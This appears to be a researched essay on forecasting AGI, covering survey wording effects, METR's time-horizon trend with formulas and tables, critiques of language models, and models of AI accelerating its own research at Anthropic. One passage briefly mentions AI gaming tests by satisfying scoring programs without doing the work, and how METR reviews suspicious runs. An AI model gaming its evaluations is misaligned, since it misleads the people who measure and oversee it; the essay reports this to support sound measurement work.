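The effect of wording can be far larger when people estimate small chances. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's wording, and were much lower when the question included the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, so they may be less easily swayed.

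### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In LEAP's first wave in 2025, Tetlock and Karger described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's and match a competent assistant at well-defined tasks of up to an hour. In the rapid scenario, it would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develop new cures for cancer on its own.

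Critics objected that even the slow scenario included large advances in AI, and that panelists had no way to choose anything less. Someone who expected AI to stall would still have to pick the slow scenario, and the label "slow" might persuade others that such advances were the least they should expect.

A researcher at the institute replied that the question was which scenario would match reality best, so "slow" also covered everything slower. He said some people thought AI had already reached that level. His reply clarifies what the choice meant, but the label could still have influenced the answers. The software part of the scenario looks less extreme now than it did to the critics. In May 2026, METR measured a system that completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Such a system may well complete half of the eight-hour ones.

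The other objection was more damaging. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than the probability of each scenario. The average expert's prediction was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, but the institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

A predicted share of the vote can differ from the probability of the outcome. Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that no one will. Another is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. Both would predict a 23% share for "rapid", although the second gives rapid progress no chance.

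A panelist who expects "rapid" to get an average of 23% of the vote could put its chance of winning a majority anywhere from 0% to 46%. The chance can't be higher because a 46% chance of getting half the votes already contributes 23 points to the average.

The institute at first defended its presentation, arguing that asking people to predict their peers' judgement is an established way to reward good forecasts when a question has no objective answer. It later changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. LEAP's 2026 AGI question does not have this problem, because respondents give the probability of a majority verdict.

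### Uneven abilities

A deeper objection is that no wording could fix the problem, because AGI is not a single threshold. AI can be far better than people at some tasks and still worse at others, so it may never be at human level in everything at once. By the time its weakest abilities match ours, its strongest will have been superhuman for years, and much of what people hope for or fear from AGI may already have happened.

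The 2023 survey supports the premise. Respondents gave at least even odds that AI would be able to do 33 of the 39 listed tasks within ten years, but put HLMI 24 years away. They also seem to have been wrong about the order. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, which they dated even later than HLMI. The Riemann hypothesis fell in November 2026. (Whether that proof meets the survey's milestone is itself a matter of wording. The survey required AI to solve the problem without further human input, and a mathematician found this proof with AI. LEAP's version counts substantial help, so the proof plainly meets it.)

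The usual reply is that "all tasks" remains well defined even if AI improves unevenly. Each task has a date when AI can first do it as well as people, and the milestone is the latest of those dates. AI can match people on the tasks in any order, and it doesn't have to resemble a person along the way.

The reply is logically sound, provided that the list of tasks stays fixed. Otherwise, new kinds of work would keep postponing the date, which is why LEAP measures AI against people's performance in 2025 and the 2019 survey specified tasks that people could do at the time. But a forecast of when AI will be able to do the last task depends on whichever task is hardest for AI, even if that task matters little. AI that could do everything except surgery would not count as HLMI, yet it could transform most of the economy and nearly all of science.

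Lower thresholds avoid this but bring back the vagueness. "90% of tasks" is undefined until someone decides how to count tasks, and weighting them by hours worked will give a different answer from weighting them by wages. LEAP compromises by allowing AI to fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in an occupation, but AI must still pass in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one that is hard to automate could delay the date even if AI passed in all the others.

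The objection shows that a date for "all tasks" is a poor guide to when AI will start to matter, but not that AGI forecasts are meaningless. It is a good reason to forecast several narrower milestones, such as the automation of coding or of AI research.

### The disagreement that remains

Experts still disagree widely when they all answer the same question. LEAP asked its experts, in identical wording, how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. LEAP also asked what share of sales from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI. The top quarter expected at least 50%, and the bottom quarter expected 10% or less.

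These differences have little to do with the forecasters' professions. LEAP compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on each suitable question. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected by chance alone.

The AI Futures Project gives earlier dates than LEAP's experts do, even though its milestone is harder than theirs in most respects. A shared definition would therefore probably widen the gap between their forecasts.

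Much of the remaining disagreement is about the meaning of evidence that both sides accept. Some people expect automating AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes a small pilot survey that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2025 because people disagreed about what measurements of AI's research ability implied. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to suppose that certain events had happened, and then to predict how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change.

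The two camps also differ less about the near future than their AGI dates suggest. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted AI progress in 2025 about equally well.

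## The argument from past trends

The simplest way to forecast AGI is to extend the line on a chart. The argument goes like this:

1. Some measure of AI ability has grown steadily for years.
2. It will keep growing at a similar rate.
3. A certain level of the measure amounts to AGI, or to a major step towards it such as automated coding.
4. So AGI, or that step, will arrive when the line reaches that level.

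The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true. But a chart shows only past growth, so forecasters who accept the same chart can still disagree about how long the growth will last and what level is high enough.

An early version of the argument used computing power. In her 2020 model, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. Her lowest estimate, about 10²⁴ operations, was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Weighing these and several estimates in between gave her a median forecast of about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 two years later. The lowest estimate was too small, since GPT-4's training probably took more than 10²⁴ operations and GPT-4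 was not AGI. Forecasters now mostly extrapolate from what AI can do.

### METR's time horizon

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An AI with a two-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take an engineer two hours, which most people find easier to understand than a score of 60% on a coding test.

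METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. The AI's time doesn't matter, though it is typically several times faster than a person when it succeeds.

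METR then fits a curve to each AI's results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, α reflects the AI's overall ability, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If α is 4.2, β is 0.7 and *t* is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. At an 80% chance the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes.

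METR's early data showed a similar gap of about two doublings. Toby Ord pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that, at the rate of progress then, AI would take another 14 months to go from succeeding at a task 50% of the time to succeeding 80% of the time.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI has an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

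The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models. Those up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
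| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They predicted that if this continued and the results carried over to real work, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years. Growth has since been faster. With an enlarged set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

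When METR added the Mythos preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR said measurement was becoming harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

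### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait for any target is:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

If the present horizon is 16 hours and the target is a work year of 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 125-fold, or double about seven times. Starting from May 2026, that would take 28 months (until September 2028) if each doubling takes four months, or 49 months (until June 2030) if each takes seven.

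| Target | 89-day doubling | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 25 months | 34 months | 60 months |

Tripling the target from one work year to three adds six months to the forecast at a four-month doubling time. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven adds 21 months, even if the target stays the same. The exact target therefore matters less than the doubling time, unless the proposed targets are very far apart.

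Requiring a higher success rate also makes the projected date later. The Mythos preview's 80% horizon was just over three hours, so it would have to double 9.3 times to reach a work year. That would take 37 months at the faster pace and 65 at the slower one.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a work year in this way. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different random selections of models to get a range of dates. The range shows how much the date depends on which models are in the sample. It doesn't account for the chance that METR's tasks are unrepresentative or that the trend will change, so even a narrow range would be weak evidence that the date is right.

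### How solid the measurements are

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although times vary a lot between people and some tasks had no successful human attempts. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

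This is fairly reassuring for forecasting, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line on the chart up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast date by about five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower. But ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more capable people for the harder tasks. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

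The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though most of the models were the same. That change alone makes the projected date of a work-year horizon about eight months earlier. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the length of the others.

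Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, question whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

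Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's. Their finding matters more for forecasts. The longest tasks in the set take about 30 hours, so six of the seven doublings between 16 hours and a work year lie beyond the tasks METR had tested. Difficulty might rise slowly over that range, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, or it might rise unusually fast.

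By early 2026 the best models passed almost all of the tests. Cotra, who now works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. The interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or 15 months at a four-month doubling time. Cotra guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, whether or not anyone could measure it. If it was 100 hours in December 2026 and kept doubling every four months, it would reach a work year 17 months later.

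AI can also game a test by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. METR searches for suspicious runs, and human reviewers check them and correct the scores, so crude cheating probably explains little of the trend. A bigger concern is that companies train models heavily on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and most of METR's tasks are problems of this kind. The horizon may therefore be growing faster than AI's ability at work that no program can score.

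### Whether growth will continue

METR's horizon has grown while companies have spent more and more on computing power, and that spending can't keep growing forever. If a training run costs $1 billion and the price triples each year, a run five years later will cost $243 billion. The supply of human-written text is also limited. Companies have partly made up for this with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces whatever led to success.

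Reinforcement learning may explain why growth sped up after 2024. It began as a small part of training, so companies could increase it much faster than their total computing power. Once it takes up a large share, it can only grow about as fast as the total, and the horizon may return to its slower trend. If this happened after one more year of four-month doublings, the horizon would have doubled three times. The remaining four doublings would take about 28 months, so a work-year horizon would be about 40 months away, 12 months later than if the faster pace had lasted.

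This is a good reason to doubt the 89-day doubling time as a long-run rate, but a weaker reason to expect growth to stop. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown in its published measurements. It declines to fit an S-shaped curve, in which growth eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth levels off.

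Growth could also become faster than exponential. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings would then take about 21 months, instead of 28 at a constant four months each. Any number of doublings would take less than 40 months in total, because the sum 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … never exceeds 40. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, seven would take about 38 months. Lifland and colleagues say that disagreement over whether to expect this kind of speed-up can lead to vastly different predictions.

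One reason to expect it is that long projects are often made up of shorter ones. Cotra observes that a team can easily divide a month's work on a website, although several people can't usefully split the debugging of a single failing test. If every year-long project breaks down into two-week pieces, an AI that can reliably do two-week tasks might manage projects of any size by assigning the pieces to copies of itself. Going from two weeks to a year would then require few new abilities. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

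The historical evidence is mixed. When METR compared curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a faster-than-exponential curve. The trend has since steepened, which could mean a gradual speed-up or a single change of pace. AI that speeds up AI research would also steepen the trend, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found signs of this. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

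### What horizon would be enough

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon gives no date for AGI unless we know what horizon AGI requires. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job with an eight-hour day. Its tasks mostly involve software and are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite measure of success. Most jobs require people to work with one another and decide what a good result would be.

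The people whom METR times are also new to each task. A two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, but someone who already knew the project might finish it much faster.

Horizons vary between fields too. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some kind of work is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it is 6.6 doublings behind. Growing at the same rate as the software horizon, it would reach today's software level in 27 months if the doubling time is four months, or 47 months if it is seven. So a correct forecast of automated coding could still be several years too early as a forecast of AGI.

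In some fields, an AI's horizon is a poor predictor of which tasks it can do. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found only a weak relation between how long tasks take humans and whether AI succeeds at them, both in understanding video and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Lifland and colleagues doubt that reaching any finite horizon would mean AI had automated coding. If AI must match people on projects of every length, its horizon has to be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. So for AI to automate coding, either some finite horizon must be enough, perhaps because longer projects are collections of shorter ones, or growth must eventually become faster than exponential.

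In practice, forecasters choose a target by judgement. When Kokotajlo lowered his target from three work years to one, he removed 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or about six months at the doubling rate he prefers.

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no speed-up. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when coding is automated. The uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be automated in May 2028.

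The target uplift is less uncertain than a target time horizon, but the present uplift is harder to measure. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 would move the forecast for automated coding later, to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 would move it earlier, to about September 2027.

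### Evidence from real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how well their models do real work inside the companies. METR had not measured these models, so he inferred their time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the leading model available on 1 September, the inferred horizon was almost 27 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI's real work and 9 minutes for Google's.

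A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at a four-month doubling time, AI's horizon on real work would be about 20 months behind METR's if both were growing equally fast. But Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts, so the gap was widening.

This is some of the best evidence against reading dates straight off METR's chart. Its main weakness is that a comparison at 80% success can make AI look much worse than it is. Naam discusses the objection that some of the work may be impossible. If a quarter of all requests were impossible as written, a perfect AI would succeed 75% of the time and have no 80% horizon. METR removes or repairs broken tasks, but nobody filters employees' requests this way. Anthropic, whose models may be well ahead, has not released comparable data. Four months is also a short period for estimating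 a growth rate.

AI also does worse on real work in tests that don't depend on an inferred horizon. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Deciding what is worth testing is a large part of AI research, so this failure is directly relevant to how soon a superhuman AI researcher could arrive.

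### Whether language models lack something essential

Some researchers think the trend will fail before AI reaches human level because language models, which are behind most recent progress, lack something essential.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to start his own company, thinks AI needs a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of actions. Language models learn mostly from text, which he considers too poor a source of information about the physical world. He has also argued that language models' errors compound. If each word has a 0.1% chance of making an answer irreversibly wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of staying right and a 10,000-word answer has almost none.

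The calculation is correct, but it assumes that an AI can't recover from a mistake. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons partly to models getting better at adapting to their mistakes. A model that runs its code, finds an error and fixes it can make many mistakes and still finish the task.

The results of 2026 are strong evidence against the compounding-error argument. Cotra describes AI agents writing a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer) and adapting a huge computer game to a new system, though not perfectly. Such work would take a person weeks or months. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof is valid only if every step is right. These results do less to weaken LeCun's point about the physical world, because software and mathematics hardly test it. Difficulty with the physical world could delay HLMI, which includes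 physical work, without delaying automated coding.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He wants to combine them with symbolic software that follows explicit rules. METR's data give his argument some support. If success depended only on a task's length and on chance, an AI would succeed every time or fail every time in about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at the same task. Nguyen and Fithian found that the actual figure was 83%. An AI's failures are therefore mostly concentrated in particular tasks, and a task's length only partly predicts which ones.

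A 50% success rate is also far too low for most jobs. In the simple model that Ord considers, an AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human time a task requires. If its 50% horizon were 16 hours, its 99% horizon would be 14 minutes. Raising that to 16 hours would take another six doublings, which is about two years at the faster pace and three and a half at the slower one. METR doesn't measure 99% horizons, because that would require many more very short tasks, but it expects these horizons to follow a similar trend. If they do, unreliability delays AGI by a few years but doesn't rule it out.

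Marcus's preferred remedy also supports the case for earlier dates. Programs that check mathematical proofs are symbolic software, and so are the tools that coding agents use. If language models need such tools, companies can keep supplying them.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the claims made for language models, dispute the evidence. Their 2026 essay *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argued that AI's recent mathematical results were less novel than they first appeared. They wrote it before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is hard to make the same argument about that proof, because mathematicians had failed to find one since 1859.

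Other critics say AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. Using a language model doesn't normally change what it learned in training. It can read notes from earlier work, but it doesn't build up skill and local knowledge as an employee does over several months. A faster-growing time horizon is little evidence against this objection, since METR's tasks don't require such knowledge and the people it times don't have it. An AI could complete a self-contained project that would take a newcomer a year and still be worse than an experienced employee at an ordinary week's work.

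The usual reply is that good notes can make up for a lack of learning. Cotra points out that AI agents are cheaper and far more patient than people, so they could document their work more thoroughly than any human team. She thinks this might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, though she is unsure how far it will go. But notes may be a poor substitute for judgement that people struggle to put into words, such as knowing which line of research looks promising.

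Even if continual learning requires a new method, AGI will be late only if researchers take a long time to find it. The trend since 2019 already includes one large change, from models that only continued a text to models that reason at length and use tools, and growth sped up. Researchers could test the objection by timing people who already know a project well and checking whether AI's time horizon, measured against those people, grows as fast as the horizon METR reports.

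## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

AI now helps to write the code and run the experiments behind new AI, so progress could speed up. This is the research feedback loop, in which faster research yields better AI, which speeds up research further. Extrapolating a trend leaves this out because it takes the pace of progress as given. Many leading AI researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technological revolution, and Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, attribute this expectation to the feedback loop.

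The loop has four steps:

1. AI gets better at research work, such as coding and running experiments.
2. A company therefore gets more research labour out of the same staff.
3. The extra labour, together with the computing power available for experiments, increases the total research effort.
4. The effort produces better algorithms, which the company uses to train a better AI.

Some of the gain can be lost at each step. Researchers may have to wait for computers, and discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made. A new algorithm also has no effect until the company trains a model with it. Lifland and colleagues added that delay to their forecasting model in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

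### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a simple formula for the third step in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research effort = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour is how many times faster the staff work because of AI, and compute is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. Doubling both doubles the effort, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46, because the faster researchers have no more computing power than before.

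The formula leaves out diminishing returns, but they are easy to add. A software doubling occurs when better algorithms let a company get the same result with half the computing power. Suppose each software doubling makes AI good enough to quadruple research labour, while compute stays fixed. Research effort then rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14. The next doubling will take less time than the last if it requires less than 2.14 times as much effort, and more time if it requires more.

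| Effort each doubling needs, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 12 months | 10 months | 8.5 months | 7 months |
| 2.14 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 14 months | 16 months | 19 months |

More generally, if each doubling multiplies labour by *m* and the effort needed for the next doubling by *d*, progress accelerates when *m*^0.55 is greater than *d* and slows when it is smaller. In the top row, any number of doublings would fit into about 75 months, so something outside the model, such as a physical limit, would eventually have to stop them. People call this runaway progress an intelligence explosion.

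Progress can still be fast while it is slowing down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress did not keep accelerating afterwards. Growth in computing power, which the table holds fixed, would also speed it up.

Labour can only multiply this freely once AI does nearly all of the research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher is only twice as fast, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before.

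### Faster staff and faster progress

Making a company's staff 1.7 times more productive makes its overall progress much less than 1.7 times faster. Greenblatt estimates that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from training with more computing power. Faster researchers speed up only the algorithmic part, and their experiments still need computers.

With his exponents, staff who work 1.7 times as fast produce 1.34 times as much research effort (1.7^0.55). Overall progress is then 1.23 times as fast (⅔ × 1.34 + ⅓). For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, the staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast.

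Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The choice makes a big difference:

| Speed-up of staff | Overall progress, labour exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.05 times | 1.10 times | 1.13 times |
| 1.7 times | 1.12 times | 1.23 times | 1.30 times |
| 4 times | 1.34 times | 1.76 times | 2.09 times |
| 10 times | 1.66 times | 2.70 times | 3.67 times |

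A fourfold "speed-up of staff" here means a gain worth as much to the company as having every employee think, read, code and hold meetings four times as fast. Quadrupling the headcount would be worth much less, because many people working in parallel get in one another's way. Even if last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, the speed-up is probably less than fourfold, because staff use AI for many low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

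Greenblatt wrote this in response to Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model had made staff about four times as productive. His own guess was 1.55 times. He said that if he became convinced the or speed-up really was fourfold, his median estimate for when coding would be automated would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. His disagreement with people who expected AGI sooner was therefore partly about how much AI was speeding up work at one company, which an outsider could in principle measure.

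### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR tried to measure this effect between August and October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

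METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

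METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Working alone, AI could not yet make a major difference to the parts of training that matter most, although researchers saw early hints that this might change. If METR is right, most of the acceleration so far has come from AI that helps researchers but does not yet replace them.

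Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic thought it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and, as Cotra notes, METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so some readers who saw all of it might still disagree with the conclusion.

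Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra, who did not work on METR's report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

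### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the rate by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which is consistent with their estimate. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed instead would give 1.8. Applying the same exponent of 0.8 to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4.

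A year at 1.7 times the old pace produces as much progress as about 20 months at the old pace. If AI's contribution stayed at that level, a milestone five years away at the old pace would be about three years away. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also depends on how close AI already is to that ability and whether progress keeps speeding up.

Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of turning the new evidence into a date:

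| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed-up gained per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if better software alone is enough for runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
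| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The first date is September if the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs, and July if it doesn't. The July date in the fourth row assumes that AI had barely sped up research a year earlier, while the December date assumes that the staff's reports are accurate. Of these methods, only Davidson's model and the full model allow for AI accelerating research any further, so the others' dates may be too late.

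The full model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about things like the value of extra labour. Lifland and colleagues threw out the runs that disagreed with METR's estimate and looked at when a superhuman AI researcher arrived in the rest. They also tried keeping only runs in which the speed-up had been 1.2 in May 2026. This made the date later, because in most runs that reached 1.7 by November, the speed-up was growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

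The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic and two depend at least partly on its staff's reports of their own productivity. If the company's recent progress was unusual, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

Filtering on 1.7 also treats a rough estimate as if it were exact. A result to which the group's August model gave less than a 4% chance might mean that the model was wrong, but it might also mean that METR's estimate is too high. A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously would settle on a speed-up somewhere between the old expectation and 1.7. The low end of METR's range, 1.2, would hardly have been a surprise at all. (Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.)

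Lifland and colleagues mostly blame their model. They looked for wrong settings and structural faults, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding done by AI that is close to automating it. They have therefore used the model to forecast 2027 without yet knowing why it failed to forecast 2026. In August they judged that the real world was moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027*. By November they thought that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the story.

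Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that progress has sped up but is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though if nobody slows development down, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that faster growth in computing power for experiments probably explains about as much of the acceleration as AI does. It makes sense to give researchers more computing power if they become more productive, so he expects that Anthropic has done so.

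In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast even if staff work no faster. It also reduces how much AI must have helped staff if overall progress has doubled. They would have to work three times as fast, compared with 5.3 times as fast without the extra compute.

This is a serious gap in the public evidence. It is hard to know how far this lowers METR's 80%, because METR had internal data and may have considered the question in the redacted parts. The answer also affects the forecast, because a company can move computers from other work to experiments only until it runs out, whereas AI's contribution to labour could keep growing.

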